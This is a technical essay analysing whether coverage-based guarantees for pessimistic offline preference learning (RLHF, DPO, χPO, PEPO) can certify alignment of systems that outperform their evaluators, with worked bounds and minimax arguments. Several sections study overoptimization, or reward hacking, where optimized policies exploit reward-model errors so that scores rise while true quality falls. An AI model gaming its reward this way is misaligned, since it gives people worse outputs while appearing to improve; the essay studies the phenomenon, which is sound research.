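# Can preference data align systems that outperform their human evaluators? What coverage-based guarantees do and do not rule out

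## Background: learning from preferences, coverage, and the argument to be judged

Preference learning is a family of methods for training AI systems, chiefly language models, on comparisons between answers. An evaluator looks at two candidate answers to a question and marks the better one, rather than writing the correct answer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which reached the public with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as a method for problems that are hard to specify. For example, most people can tell which of two replies is more tactful, even though nobody has a formula for a tactful reply.

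Judging is often easier than doing, so comparisons look like a natural way to train systems that outperform their teachers. A result from learning theory seems to suggest otherwise. If an algorithm learns cautiously from a fixed set of preferences, theorists can prove that the resulting system does about as well as any behaviour that the data represents well, but they have no such proof for behaviour that the data represents poorly. A system that surpasses people presumably behaves in ways that few examples in the data resemble, so one might conclude that preference data cannot align it, that is, cannot make it act as people would want. Whether this conclusion follows depends on details of the training method.

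### From comparisons to a reward

A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability, and a model can be treated as one. Training starts from a model that can already follow instructions, called the *reference policy*. Developers take a set of prompts, sample two responses to each, usually from the reference policy, and ask an evaluator which is better. The evaluator may be a person, another model or some procedure. The labelled pairs are the *preference data*. Training is *offline* if this data is fixed before training begins.

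Preference data therefore covers whatever was sampled, often from a model, and not only what people have demonstrated. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer an extreme case. They drew all the responses from a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, taking 600 for each of 1,000 prompts, and grouped them into 300,000 pairs, which a much larger model then labelled.

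A label only records which response won. To get from labels to something a computer can maximize, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a hidden score, its reward $r$, and ties the chance of winning to the difference between two scores:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

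Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ and $b$ are the two responses, and $a \succ b$ means that the evaluator prefers $a$. If the rewards are equal, each response has an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so the labels can only be used to estimate differences in reward.

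Developers then fit a *reward model*. As Lambert explains, this is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. The training loss for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. The loss shrinks as the model scores the preferred response further above the other.

The Bradley-Terry model is an idealization. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list two ways real preferences violate it: people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and different evaluators want different things. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove their main guarantee under Bradley-Terry and also prove that no guarantee of the same strength exists for general preferences.

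In the last step, the developers optimize the policy against the reward model. They can use reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of high-scoring responses, or best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Developers usually measure that distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another.

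### Overoptimization

The reward model approximates the evaluator's judgement, and developers can expect it to be accurate only where it had labels to learn from. Optimization pushes the policy toward the responses with the highest scores, some of which score high only because the reward model is wrong about them. Past a certain point, the policy's true quality falls while its score keeps rising. Researchers call this *overoptimization*, or reward hacking.

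Huang and colleagues construct a case with one prompt and four possible responses. When their size parameter is set to 10, the reference policy behaves as follows.

| Response | True reward | Probability under the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Decent | 0.5 | 50% |
| Excellent | 1 | 5% |
| Bad | 0 | 5% |
| Filler | 0 | 40% |

The average true reward of the reference policy is 0.30. If we sample and label ten pairs, there is about a 12% chance ($0.9^{20}$) that neither the excellent nor the bad response appears in any of them. In that case, the true reward function and a false one that swaps the rewards of the excellent and bad responses fit the labels equally well. If training selects the false one, a policy that simply maximizes it gives the bad response every time, for an estimated reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

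A KL penalty reduces the damage but does not prevent it. With a penalty weight of about 0.22, the optimized policy gives the bad response and the decent one 48% of the time each. Its estimated reward is 0.72, but its true reward is only 0.24, so training has made the system worse.

The same pattern appears at realistic scale. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human evaluators to label 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimized policies against them. The policies' score from the large model rose and then fell. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping the training early, and did not improve the large model's score at a given distance from the starting model. Because a model supplied the labels, the experiment measures how far the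 smaller reward models depart from the large one, but not how far the large one departs from people. A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), finds the pattern across alignment methods and model sizes.

Aouad and colleagues find that the best achievable gain grows slowly with more data, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They went from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a five-hundredfold increase that raises the square root of the logarithm by only about 40%.

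Scarce data is only one cause. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the reward mixes true quality with a spurious feature. The reward tracks quality over the responses the starting model usually gives, and their average quality is 0.74. But the response with the highest reward, which the starting model gives 2% of the time, has a quality of 0.4, and strong optimization moves the policy to that response. If the evaluators themselves favour the spurious feature, more labels of the same kind will not correct the reward.

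### Pessimism and coverage

*Pessimism* is a cautious way of learning from incomplete data. The algorithm considers every reward function consistent with the data, rather than a single fitted one. It scores each policy by its lowest value under any of these functions and picks the policy with the highest score.

In the example with four responses, two reward functions fit the labels. Always giving the excellent response is worth 1 under the true function and 0 under the false one, so its worst case is 0. Always giving the decent response is worth 0.5 under both. No policy has a worst case above 0.5 (choosing between the excellent and bad responses with equal probability also gives 0.5), so the pessimist can choose the decent response. This choice is safe and better than the reference policy, but it misses the best response because the data don't distinguish that response from the worst.

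Enumerating all reward functions is impractical for a language model. χPO, an algorithm by Huang and colleagues, gets a similar effect by supplementing the KL penalty with a second penalty that grows much faster for responses the reference policy rarely gives. With the same false reward function and penalty weight as before, its policy gives the bad response about 15% of the time instead of 48%. Its true reward is 0.36, above the starting point of 0.30, whereas KL alone ended below that starting point.

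How well a pessimist can do depends on *coverage*, the degree to which the data represents the responses that a policy gives. The *coverage coefficient* measures this by averaging, over the responses that the policy gives, how many times likelier each is under that policy than under the reference policy. The reference policy itself scores 1. A policy that always gives the decent response scores 2, because the reference policy gives that response half the time. A policy that always gives the excellent response scores 20, and Huang and colleagues call it hopeless to compete with that response on so little data. This depends on the size of the dataset, since a hundred pairs from the same reference policy would contain the excellent response about ten times.

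The coefficient can become enormous for long responses. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) shows that probability ratios multiply over a sequence of decisions, so the error bound for the simplest method of judging a policy from old data grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. In a text response, each word is one of these decisions. If a policy makes each of 500 words 5% likelier than the reference policy did, the whole response becomes about 40 billion times likelier.

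### Three senses of "beyond human"

The phrase runs together at least three situations, and they call for different treatment.

People can recognize that some explanations, designs or poems are better than the alternatives even though they could never have produced them. Much of today's training already involves answers of this kind. Lambert reports that strong models now write better training answers than most human writers can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, which is consistent with the idea that models surpass people at writing answers before they surpass them at judging answers.

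Other answers are *hard to judge unaided*. An evaluator who has twenty minutes to check a long proof, or a change to a large program, may prefer the version that reads well and miss an error that makes it wrong. The evaluator could catch the error with help, such as a second model that points to the suspect line or a proof checker that verifies the proof.

Finally, some answers have *no dependable check*. An example is advice on how to design an institution that should still work in fifty years. The outcome will be known too late to serve as a label, no program can compute it, and an assistant that argues for one plan over another may be no more reliable than the plan's author.

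Coverage compares a policy with the source of the samples, and its definition does not involve human ability. A strong reference policy may often give recognizable answers that no evaluator could have written, and the data then covers those answers. An answer that any schoolchild could produce may be missing from the data if its format is odd.

### The argument in premises

The argument below is a reconstruction. It combines a theorem about offline learning with a claim about systems that outperform humans, and that claim is not part of the theorem.

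1. Pessimistic learning from a fixed set of preference data has a performance guarantee only relative to policies that the data covers well.
2. The data does not cover beyond-human policies well.
3. Therefore preference data cannot be guaranteed to align a beyond-human system.

Many people would like to draw a stronger conclusion, which takes a further step:

4. Therefore preference data cannot align a beyond-human system.

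Premise 1 has good support. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form and say that matching the well-covered policies is "effectively the best one can hope for" in the purely offline setting. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reaches a guarantee with the same restriction by a different method. Its learned policy is comparable to any policy of a certain class, provided the dataset covers it.

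Premise 2 is much less secure. Trained policies do move far from their starting point. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) cites a training run in which responses became, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times likelier than under the starting model, and gives this as a reason to collect new labels during training. But the figure measures distance, and a policy can move far without improving. It also treats each response separately, as if a label on one carried no information about another. The theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues makes that assumption explicit by drawing the quality of every response independently. In their experiments, however, none of the test prompts appeared in the training data, and optimization still raised the true score on them. The test responses came from the same model as the training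 responses, so this is evidence of generalization close to the data but not far from it.

The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that the labels track what people would want if they were fully informed. If evaluators make the same mistake every time, even a policy with perfect coverage may be bad, so the argument is too optimistic about the covered cases. The assumption is most plausible for recognizable answers.

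The possible replies do not all strike at the same place. In the order in which they come up for judgement:

| Reply | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| Calculate what the guarantee gives for a particular policy | The vague word "well" in premises 1 and 2 |
| Separate a limit on proof from a limit on ability | The step from 3 to 4 |
| Ask only for proof that training does not make the system worse | Conclusion 3, by asking for a weaker guarantee |
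| Collect new labels on the model's own answers | The fixed dataset in premise 1 |
| Rely on features that covered and uncovered answers share | Premise 2, by measuring coverage through features |
| Check whether the labels are correct | The unstated assumption, with a result that could help or hurt the argument |
| Train a model that ends up stronger than its evaluators | The step from 3 to 4, by producing counterexamples |
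| Replace labels with automatic checks | The reach of the conclusion, since other training signals may work where preference data does not |
| Give the evaluator assistance | The unstated assumption, for answers that are hard to judge unaided |

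## Working out what the guarantee certifies for a given policy

Premises 1 and 2 both depend on the word "well". The theory replaces that word with a number, so we can work out what the guarantee certifies for any given policy.

The first step is to choose a *comparator policy*, the policy that the trained system is supposed to match. The next is to compute how well the preference data covers it. Putting that coverage and the number of labels into the bound gives the largest amount by which the trained system could still fall short of the comparator. If that amount is as large as the whole range of rewards, the bound is uninformative, because every policy satisfies it, including the worst one.

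### Computing the coverage coefficient

In symbols, the coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$, as Huang and colleagues define it, is

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\ a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}\right]$$

If a policy always gives one particular answer, and the reference policy gives that answer with probability $p$, the coefficient is $1/p$. If $p$ is one in a million, the coefficient is one million.

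Under this definition, the coefficient can stay moderate for long answers, even though any exact wording is rare, because the comparator doesn't have to stick to one wording. Suppose a good answer can take thousands of forms, and the reference policy gives a good answer 1% of the time. A comparator that samples from the reference policy until it gets a good answer makes every good answer 100 times likelier than under the reference policy, so its coefficient is 100, however rare each wording is. For a single prompt, the smallest possible coefficient for a policy that gives only good answers is one divided by the reference policy's success rate.

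Developers can estimate a success rate by sampling if somebody can recognize a good answer. If 10,000 samples contain no good answers, then with 95% confidence the success rate is below 0.03% and the coefficient is above about 3,300. This estimate isn't available for answers that nobody can judge reliably. Nobody can compute the coefficient directly either, because that would require already having the beyond-human policy.

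The coefficient is also an average over prompts, so a few difficult prompts can dominate it. A comparator has a coefficient of about 1,001 if it copies the reference policy on 999 of 1,000 prompts and, on the last, always gives an answer that the reference policy gives one time in a million.

### The bound and its assumptions

The main result of Huang and colleagues, Theorem 3.1, applies to their algorithm χPO. If the developers choose the strength of its penalty to suit the comparator $\pi^\star$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

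$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\star} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left side is the shortfall, the comparator's average true reward minus the learned policy's. The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor", which the theorem does not state. The other symbols are defined below.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
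|---|---|---|
| $n$ | Number of labelled pairs | 1,000,000 |
| $R_{\max}$ | Largest possible true reward (the smallest is 0) | 1 |
| $V_{\max}$ | Cap on the reward differences that any candidate policy implies | 2 |
| $\lvert\Pi\rvert$ | Number of candidate policies that training can choose from | $\log(\lvert\Pi\rvert/\delta) = 20$ |
| $\delta$ | Probability that the bound fails | (included above) |

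The theorem assumes that the reference policy produced both responses in each pair and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model for some fixed true reward. The exponential factor comes from that model. When two rewards are far apart, the evaluator picks the better response almost every time, so one more label reveals little about the size of the gap. Huang and colleagues note that all earlier results of this type have the same exponential dependence.

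*Realizability* is the assumption that the set of candidate policies contains the one that would be optimal under χPO's penalty if the true reward were known. For a language model, this means that some setting of the weights produces that policy. Developers cannot check this directly.

The last assumption is that implied rewards are bounded. χPO treats each candidate policy as the optimum for some reward function and has no separate reward model. The implied reward can be calculated from the ratio of the candidate's probabilities to the reference policy's. $V_{\max}$ caps the differences between these implied rewards. This assumption is the least troubling, since developers can measure the differences and clip them. In principle they can always achieve $V_{\max} = 2R_{\max}$.

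### Where the coefficient comes from

Fitting the labels gives a reward estimate whose squared error, averaged over pairs from the reference policy, is some small number $\varepsilon^2$. For responses from a different policy $\pi$, the average error can be larger, but it is at most about $\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon$, which is where the square root in the bound comes from.

The shortfall has two sources, error on the comparator's responses and error on the learned policy's own responses. We chose the comparator, so we know something about its coefficient. But the learned policy comes from optimization, which may have moved it toward exactly the responses where the error is large. Without a safeguard, the bound has to contain the largest coefficient of any candidate policy, which theorists call *all-policy coverage*. Under *single-policy coverage*, the bound contains only the comparator's coefficient.

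χPO gets from the first to the second by subtracting $\beta C^\pi$ from the score of each policy, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The possible error grows only with the square root of $C^\pi$, so past some point the penalty outweighs it. Whatever the coefficient of the learned policy, $\varepsilon\sqrt{C} - \beta C$ never exceeds $\varepsilon^2/4\beta$, and the learned policy's coefficient drops out of the bound. In exchange, the penalty also counts against the comparator, which adds a term $\beta C^{\pi^\star}$ to the shortfall. The bound above results from choosing $\beta$ to balance the two.

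Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly from the labels, lacks this safeguard. χPO differs from it by one line of code. Huang and colleagues used each method to train a one-billion-parameter model to summarize posts, then had GPT-4o compare the summaries with a baseline. After one pass through the data at a standard penalty strength, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, which is no real difference. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. With a penalty ten times weaker, DPO won 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four, while χPO stayed between 50% and 53%. The pattern fits the theory, but Huang and colleagues did not compute a coverage coefficient in the experiment, and χPO also got worse with too much training at the standard penalty strength.

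### What a million labels buy

With the values in the table and the unstated constant set to 1, the bound is

$$2 \times e^{2} \times \sqrt{\frac{20\,C}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.066\sqrt{C}$$

Rewards run from 0 to 1, so the bound is empty once $C$ exceeds about 229.

This calculation assumes that the developers tuned $\beta$ to a particular comparator. If they have none in mind, they can choose a single $\beta$ that works for all comparators, but then $C$ replaces $\sqrt{C}$ in the bound. The bound becomes $0.066\,C$, which guarantees nothing when $C$ is above about 15. The number of labels needed for a given shortfall grows with the square of $C$ instead of in proportion to it. Huang and colleagues prove that, when a class of bounded reward functions generates the candidates, some $\beta$ achieves the better rate for every comparator. However, they say it is unclear how to find that $\beta$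 from data, since it depends on the true reward.

| Comparator | $C$ | Shortfall, tuned $\beta$ | Shortfall, one $\beta$ for all | Labels for a shortfall of 0.1, tuned $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference policy | 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 440,000 |
| Best of 11 samples, chosen by a perfect judge | 5.8 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 2.5 million |
| Always an answer of probability 1 in 20 | 20 | 0.30 | empty | 8.7 million |
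| Best of 100 samples, chosen by a perfect judge | 50 | 0.47 | empty | 22 million |
| Always an answer of probability 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | empty | empty | 440 billion |

A bound below 1 may still be useless. If the comparator is only 0.1 better than the reference policy and the shortfall is 0.3, training could have made the system worse. The bound certifies an improvement only when the comparator's advantage over the reference policy exceeds the shortfall. This requires a coefficient below about 21 for an advantage of 0.3, and below about 2.3 for an advantage of 0.1.

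The guarantee can still certify real improvements. Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5. The best of 11 samples has an average reward of 0.92. Subtracting the allowed shortfall of 0.16 leaves a certified value of 0.76 for the χPO policy, well above the reference policy's average. The best of 100 samples averages 0.99, but the allowed shortfall grows to 0.47, which lowers the certified value to 0.52. In this example, 11 samples give the highest certified value, and with more labels the best number would be larger.

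These figures rest on favorable assumptions. If the hidden constant were 3 instead of 1, the bound would be empty above a coefficient of 25. A reward range of 1 also means that evaluators prefer the best possible answer to the worst only 73% of the time, and most people are surely more consistent than that. A range of 3 raises that rate to 95% and $V_{\max}$ to 6. The bound is then empty at a million labels for every comparator, including the reference policy, for which a non-empty bound would take 13 million labels.

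The value assumed for the log term is even more optimistic. A value of 20, with a 5% chance of failure, allows for about 24 million candidate policies. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has so many possible settings that counting each as a separate policy gives a log term of about 11 billion. Measures that count nearly identical policies as one can give a much smaller number, but anyone claiming a certificate for an actual language model would first have to supply that number. The example is best read as showing how the guarantee weakens as the coefficient grows.

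### Other guarantees of the same kind

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) applies pessimism more literally. Its algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case advantage over a fixed source of responses, such as the one that generated the data. It must use advantages because the labels only carry information about differences in reward.

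Their coefficient measures how wrong a candidate reward function can be about the gap between the comparator and the fixed source, relative to how wrong it is on the pairs in the data. It is zero if the comparator is the fixed source itself. If the candidate reward functions have no structure, the coefficient can be as large as the square root of the largest probability ratio. With structure it can be much smaller, because labels on some responses then also restrict the rewards of others. The reply about shared features relies on this possibility.

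With the same inputs and the constant set to 1 as before, the worst-case shortfall for the one-in-a-million answer is about 23 instead of 66. Both bounds are vacuous, so changing the theorem does not produce a useful guarantee for this comparator. Zhan and colleagues' analysis may give a smaller coefficient, but they acknowledge that the central step of FREEHAND is hard to compute in general. χPO is practical to run, but its analysis can't take advantage of the structure.

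Zhan and colleagues also compare their result with a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues, which assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The number of labels needed then grows in proportion to $d$ and to the square of a coefficient based on those features. Zhan and colleagues recover this result as a special case, up to logarithmic factors. The linear guarantee is attractive if someone knows the right features, but nobody knows them for the quality of a long text.

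All these calculations measure the comparator against whatever produced the responses, which need not be the model being trained. Developers often train a small model on answers from larger proprietary ones whose probabilities they can't see, so they can't compute the coefficient or apply χPO's penalty against the right distribution. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with PEPO, an ensemble method that splits the labels into separate subsets and trains one policy on each. PEPO then bases each response's probability on the lowest that any policy assigns it, so a response becomes likely only if it is likely under all of them.

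The resulting bound grows with $\sqrt{C}$ for every comparator, and using it doesn't require knowing $C$ or the source of the data. But the proof treats each prompt and each response as a separate entry in a table, so the number of labels required grows with the number of prompts multiplied by the square of the number of possible responses. For 1,000 prompts with 1,000 possible responses each, that product is a billion. With a reward range of 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound gives no information about a comparator with a coefficient of 1 until there are about 8 billion labels. A language model has far more than 1,000 possible responses to each prompt.

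Barla and colleagues used PEPO and DPO to train models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on responses from a mixture of other models. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose over the first few passes through the data and then fell, while PEPO's remained higher. These large runs used a faster approximation that combines the ensemble word by word, so they support the method more than the theorem.

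The theorem still has a consequence for premise 2. If a stronger model wrote the responses, the data may cover answers that the model being trained almost never gives.

### When preferences go in circles

All of these guarantees assume that every response has a score, but no set of scores fits circular preferences. Circular preferences may leave no best response, so theorists use a different goal, the *minimax winner*. This is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent, and no opponent beats it more than half the time.

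Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough to reach this goal. They construct two problems that differ only in the preferences. In both, some minimax winner is well covered, meaning that it makes no response more than twice as likely as the reference policy does. Yet any algorithm, with any number of labels, falls short of the goal by at least a fixed amount on one of the two problems.

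For example, suppose the data contain answers A and B in equal numbers but never a third answer, C, and evaluators are split evenly between A and B. In one possible world, A beats C 75% of the time and C always beats B, so A is the minimax winner. In another, A and B are swapped, so B is the winner. The labels look the same in both worlds. The best hedge is to choose each of the three answers with equal probability, and even then some opponent wins 58% of the time.

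Under Bradley-Terry, missing data about C would not weaken the guarantee, because it only requires matching covered policies such as "always A". A minimax winner must also be preferred to C at least half the time, so its guarantee depends on the missing data. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* gives an offline guarantee for general preferences, and its coefficient therefore takes the worst case over all opponents. The positive result from Huang and colleagues requires somewhat less coverage. For whatever policy training produces, the data must cover an opponent nearly as strong as the strongest one.

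Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, instead change the goal to finding a policy that evaluators prefer to any competitor restricted to responses the data could contain. In the example, A, B and any mixture of the two now qualify. This seems a sensible repair, but the guarantee is weaker because the policy could still lose to a response the data could not contain, and those responses may be the ones that matter for a beyond-human system.

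It is less clear how badly real preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning* describes two judges trained from the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same data. One scored each answer separately, as Bradley-Terry requires, and the other compared two answers directly. On the reasoning questions of a standard benchmark, the direct judge was 94.8% accurate and the scoring judge 87.8%. In the other categories, they were within two percentage points of each other. The direct judge also had the advantage of processing both answers together, so the gap doesn't prove that the preferences are circular.

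### Probability ratios in real training

The coefficients in the examples so far are small compared with measurements from actual models. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning* takes the background section's figure of $e^{25}$, an average ratio between a trained policy and its starting point, from a chart by Bai and colleagues. If the chart shows the average ratio, that average is the coverage coefficient. If it shows the average logarithm of the ratio, which is the KL divergence, the coefficient is at least $e^{25}$, because the average of a quantity is never smaller than $e$ raised to the average of its logarithm.

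Inserting $e^{25}$ into the worked bound gives an allowed shortfall of about 18,000 on a scale from 0 to 1. More than 300 trillion labels would be needed to bring it down to 1. (χPO's own penalty would keep its policy from drifting that far at any reasonable strength.)

The same paper also considers using Google's Gemma-7B-it to generate training data for the smaller Gemma-2B-it, and reports an average KL divergence of 456.4 between the two over 15,000 prompts. If this is the divergence of the small model from the large one, the small model's coefficient has at least 199 digits. Gemma-2B-it is presumably the weaker model, so a coefficient this large does not indicate superior ability. The bound is as uninformative for an ordinary small model as it would be for one that outperforms humans.

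*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning* concludes that a fixed dataset is unlikely to be enough for learning the optimal policy. That seems right for the optimal policy, but it doesn't settle premise 2. Both measurements concern one particular model, and each of its habits of wording, length and format multiplies the ratio whether or not it improves the answer. Another policy could give equally good answers in the reference policy's style, with a far smaller coefficient.

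Premise 2 is therefore a claim about how often the reference policy already gives answers of the required quality. Under the worked example's generous inputs, if the reference policy gives such answers less than once in 229 samples on a typical prompt, the bound gives no useful guarantee relative to a comparator that always gives them. If it gives them once in ten samples, the allowed shortfall is about 0.21, and the premise fails for any answers that are better than the reference policy's average by more than that.

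## Telling a limit on proof from a limit on ability

When a bound is empty, the trained system may fail, or it may do very well even though no one has proved that it would. Getting from conclusion 3 ("cannot be guaranteed to align") to conclusion 4 ("cannot align") requires ruling out the second possibility.

A *certification limit* is a boundary beyond which we have no proof that the trained system behaves well, though it may. A *capability ceiling* is a level of performance the system cannot exceed. The coverage guarantee establishes a certification limit, but conclusion 4 depends on a capability ceiling.

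### A floor with nothing above it

Huang and colleagues prove that the learned policy's value is at least the comparator's value minus the allowed shortfall, but their bound sets no upper limit. A small example with one prompt and three possible responses shows how far above that minimum a learner can end up.

| Response | True reward | Probability under the reference policy | Coefficient of always giving it |
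|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.2 | 50% | 2 |
| Good | 0.6 | 49.9% | 2 |
| Best | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

With a million labelled pairs and the other inputs from the previous section's worked example, the bound guarantees nothing for any coefficient above about 229. A policy with a coefficient of 229 or less can give the best response at most 48% of the time, so its value is at most 0.79. The highest value the bound guarantees, across all comparators, is about 0.51.

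A learner without pessimism estimates the three rewards from the labels and always gives the response with the highest estimate. The best response appears in about 2,000 of the million pairs, about half of them with the good response. Evaluators prefer the best response in 60% of those roughly 1,000 comparisons, and the sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points. The learner will almost certainly rank it first and earn a reward of 1, which is more than any policy for which the bound is informative.

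Part of the gap arises because the log term of 20 allows for far more candidate policies than this problem needs. But even with three candidates, the theorem still allows a shortfall of 0.95 against the best response. The labels contain enough information to find that response, but the theorem can't prove that they do.

Sometimes the limit comes entirely from the method of proof. Jiang and Xie describe a problem with one state and two actions, where the data comes from choosing an action at random at every step. Importance sampling, the simple method whose error bound grows exponentially with length, can estimate the value of always taking the first action, but it multiplies in a ratio of 2 at each step. The product is about $10^{15}$ after 50 steps, which makes the guarantee useless. Because the state never changes, we can avoid this limit by using the same data to estimate the reward for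 each action directly, which takes only a modest dataset.

### What a minimax lower bound rules out

Theorists can also show that no cleverer method or proof would help, using a *minimax lower bound*. The bound states that every learning method loses at least a fixed amount on its worst problem in a given family.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove such a bound for a simple case. The learner sees $N$ recorded choices with their rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and must pick one action. The family contains every problem in which the data includes the best action with probability at least $1/C$. For $C$ of at least 2, every method has some problem in the family on which its expected loss is at least of the order of

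$$\min\left(1, \sqrt{\frac{C}{N}}\right)$$

If the best action has a probability of one in a million and there are a million records, the loss is a constant fraction of the reward range, because the data look nearly the same whether the rare action is the best or the worst. These records contain rewards instead of comparisons, but comparisons usually carry less information, so they are unlikely to make the problem easier. The formula also depends on $C$ and the amount of data in the same way as the bound for χPO, so a better proof could not improve that dependence without further assumptions.

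Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a lower bound for preference labels specifically. It covers every method that learns from $n$ pairs sampled from the starting policy, including DPO. The goal is to recover a target policy $\pi^*$, the one that would be optimal under a KL penalty if the true reward were known. For some target in the family, the expected error is at least of the order of

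$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi)\big] \;\gtrsim\; \min\left(\frac{C}{n}, \frac{1}{d^2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of possible responses and $C$ is a coverage coefficient based on features.

The proof uses a starting policy chosen to make learning hard. The policy strongly favours one response and makes all the others equally rare, while every candidate target spreads its probability almost evenly across the responses. With 100 responses and a favourite about 22,000 times likelier than each of the others, 99% of the pairs contain the favourite twice and provide no information to the learner.

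The theorem is easy to over-read because it measures error as distance from the target policy, and Kim and colleagues don't state a lower bound on lost reward. In the example with 100 responses, the bound never exceeds about 0.0001 if we set the hidden constant to 1. A policy that close to the target can lose at most 0.007 in reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound also shrinks toward zero as the number of labeled pairs grows beyond about 220 million in this example. Accuracy requires many labels when coverage is poor, but the number is finite as long as the starting policy gives every response some probability.

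### Worst cases and ordinary cases

A minimax argument fixes the method first and then picks a bad problem for it, so different methods can fail on different problems. In the earlier example with four responses, the labels fit two reward functions that swap the excellent response and the bad one. A program that ignores the data and always prints the excellent response is perfect under one function and useless under the other. The lower bound guarantees that each method has a bad case somewhere in the family, but it doesn't establish whether the problem we actually face is such a case.

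*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) analyses methods that estimate the reward of each action, adjust the estimate for uncertainty and pick the action with the highest result. The adjustment is downward in pessimistic methods and upward in optimistic ones. With a suitable adjustment, both kinds are minimax optimal, so the minimax criterion does not distinguish between them. Which does better depends on the problem.

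This result is compatible with that of Rashidinejad and colleagues, who only consider problems in which the data covers the best action to a stated degree. Pessimism exploits that coverage, and they find it optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They also find that simply picking the action with the best average record can fail badly, because a rarely tried action may look good by luck. The other analysis does not assume this coverage. Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022), in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, take that analysis's result as a sign that pessimism may have no special role in offline learning.

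According to Premise 2, the data does not cover the best policies well. If so, the main theoretical reason for preferring pessimism over other methods is weakest in the cases the argument is about, and a limit on what pessimistic methods can achieve there is little evidence of a limit on other methods.

We can also judge methods by their average result over the problems we expect to meet, instead of by their worst case. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, by this standard, the greedy policy, which gives the response with the highest expected reward in light of the data, does at least as well as any other, including the pessimistic one. Suppose we have some reason to think that the true reward function in the example with four responses is 60% likely. The greedy policy gives the excellent response, for an expected reward of 0.6, while the pessimistic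 policy gets a certain 0.5. The greedy policy also has a 40% chance of getting no reward. That risk may be acceptable when training a summarizer but not when training a system whose mistakes could be disastrous. The result also depends on starting with the right probabilities, and it's hard to see where they would come from for beyond-human answers.

### The case for a real ceiling

There are two good arguments that some ceilings exist, one of which concerns missing information. Gabbianelli and colleagues study a learner that sees only the rewards of actions chosen by another policy. That policy may rarely take the actions with the best rewards. If it never takes some of them, the learner can match the optimal policy only by luck, because it has no way to tell those actions from bad ones. The argument assumes that labels on some responses carry no information about others, which the reply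 about shared features denies.

The other argument is about pessimism itself, and it holds even if the labels contain all the information needed. A pessimistic algorithm avoids responses that the data covers poorly, so it may not give an excellent answer even when it has correctly identified one.

For χPO we can work out how strong this effect is. Write $z(a)$ for the number of times likelier the optimal policy under its mixed penalty (KL plus the faster-growing chi-squared penalty) makes response $a$ than the reference policy does. For any two responses to the same prompt, Huang and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy implies

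$$z(a) + \log z(a) - z(b) - \log z(b) = \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}$$

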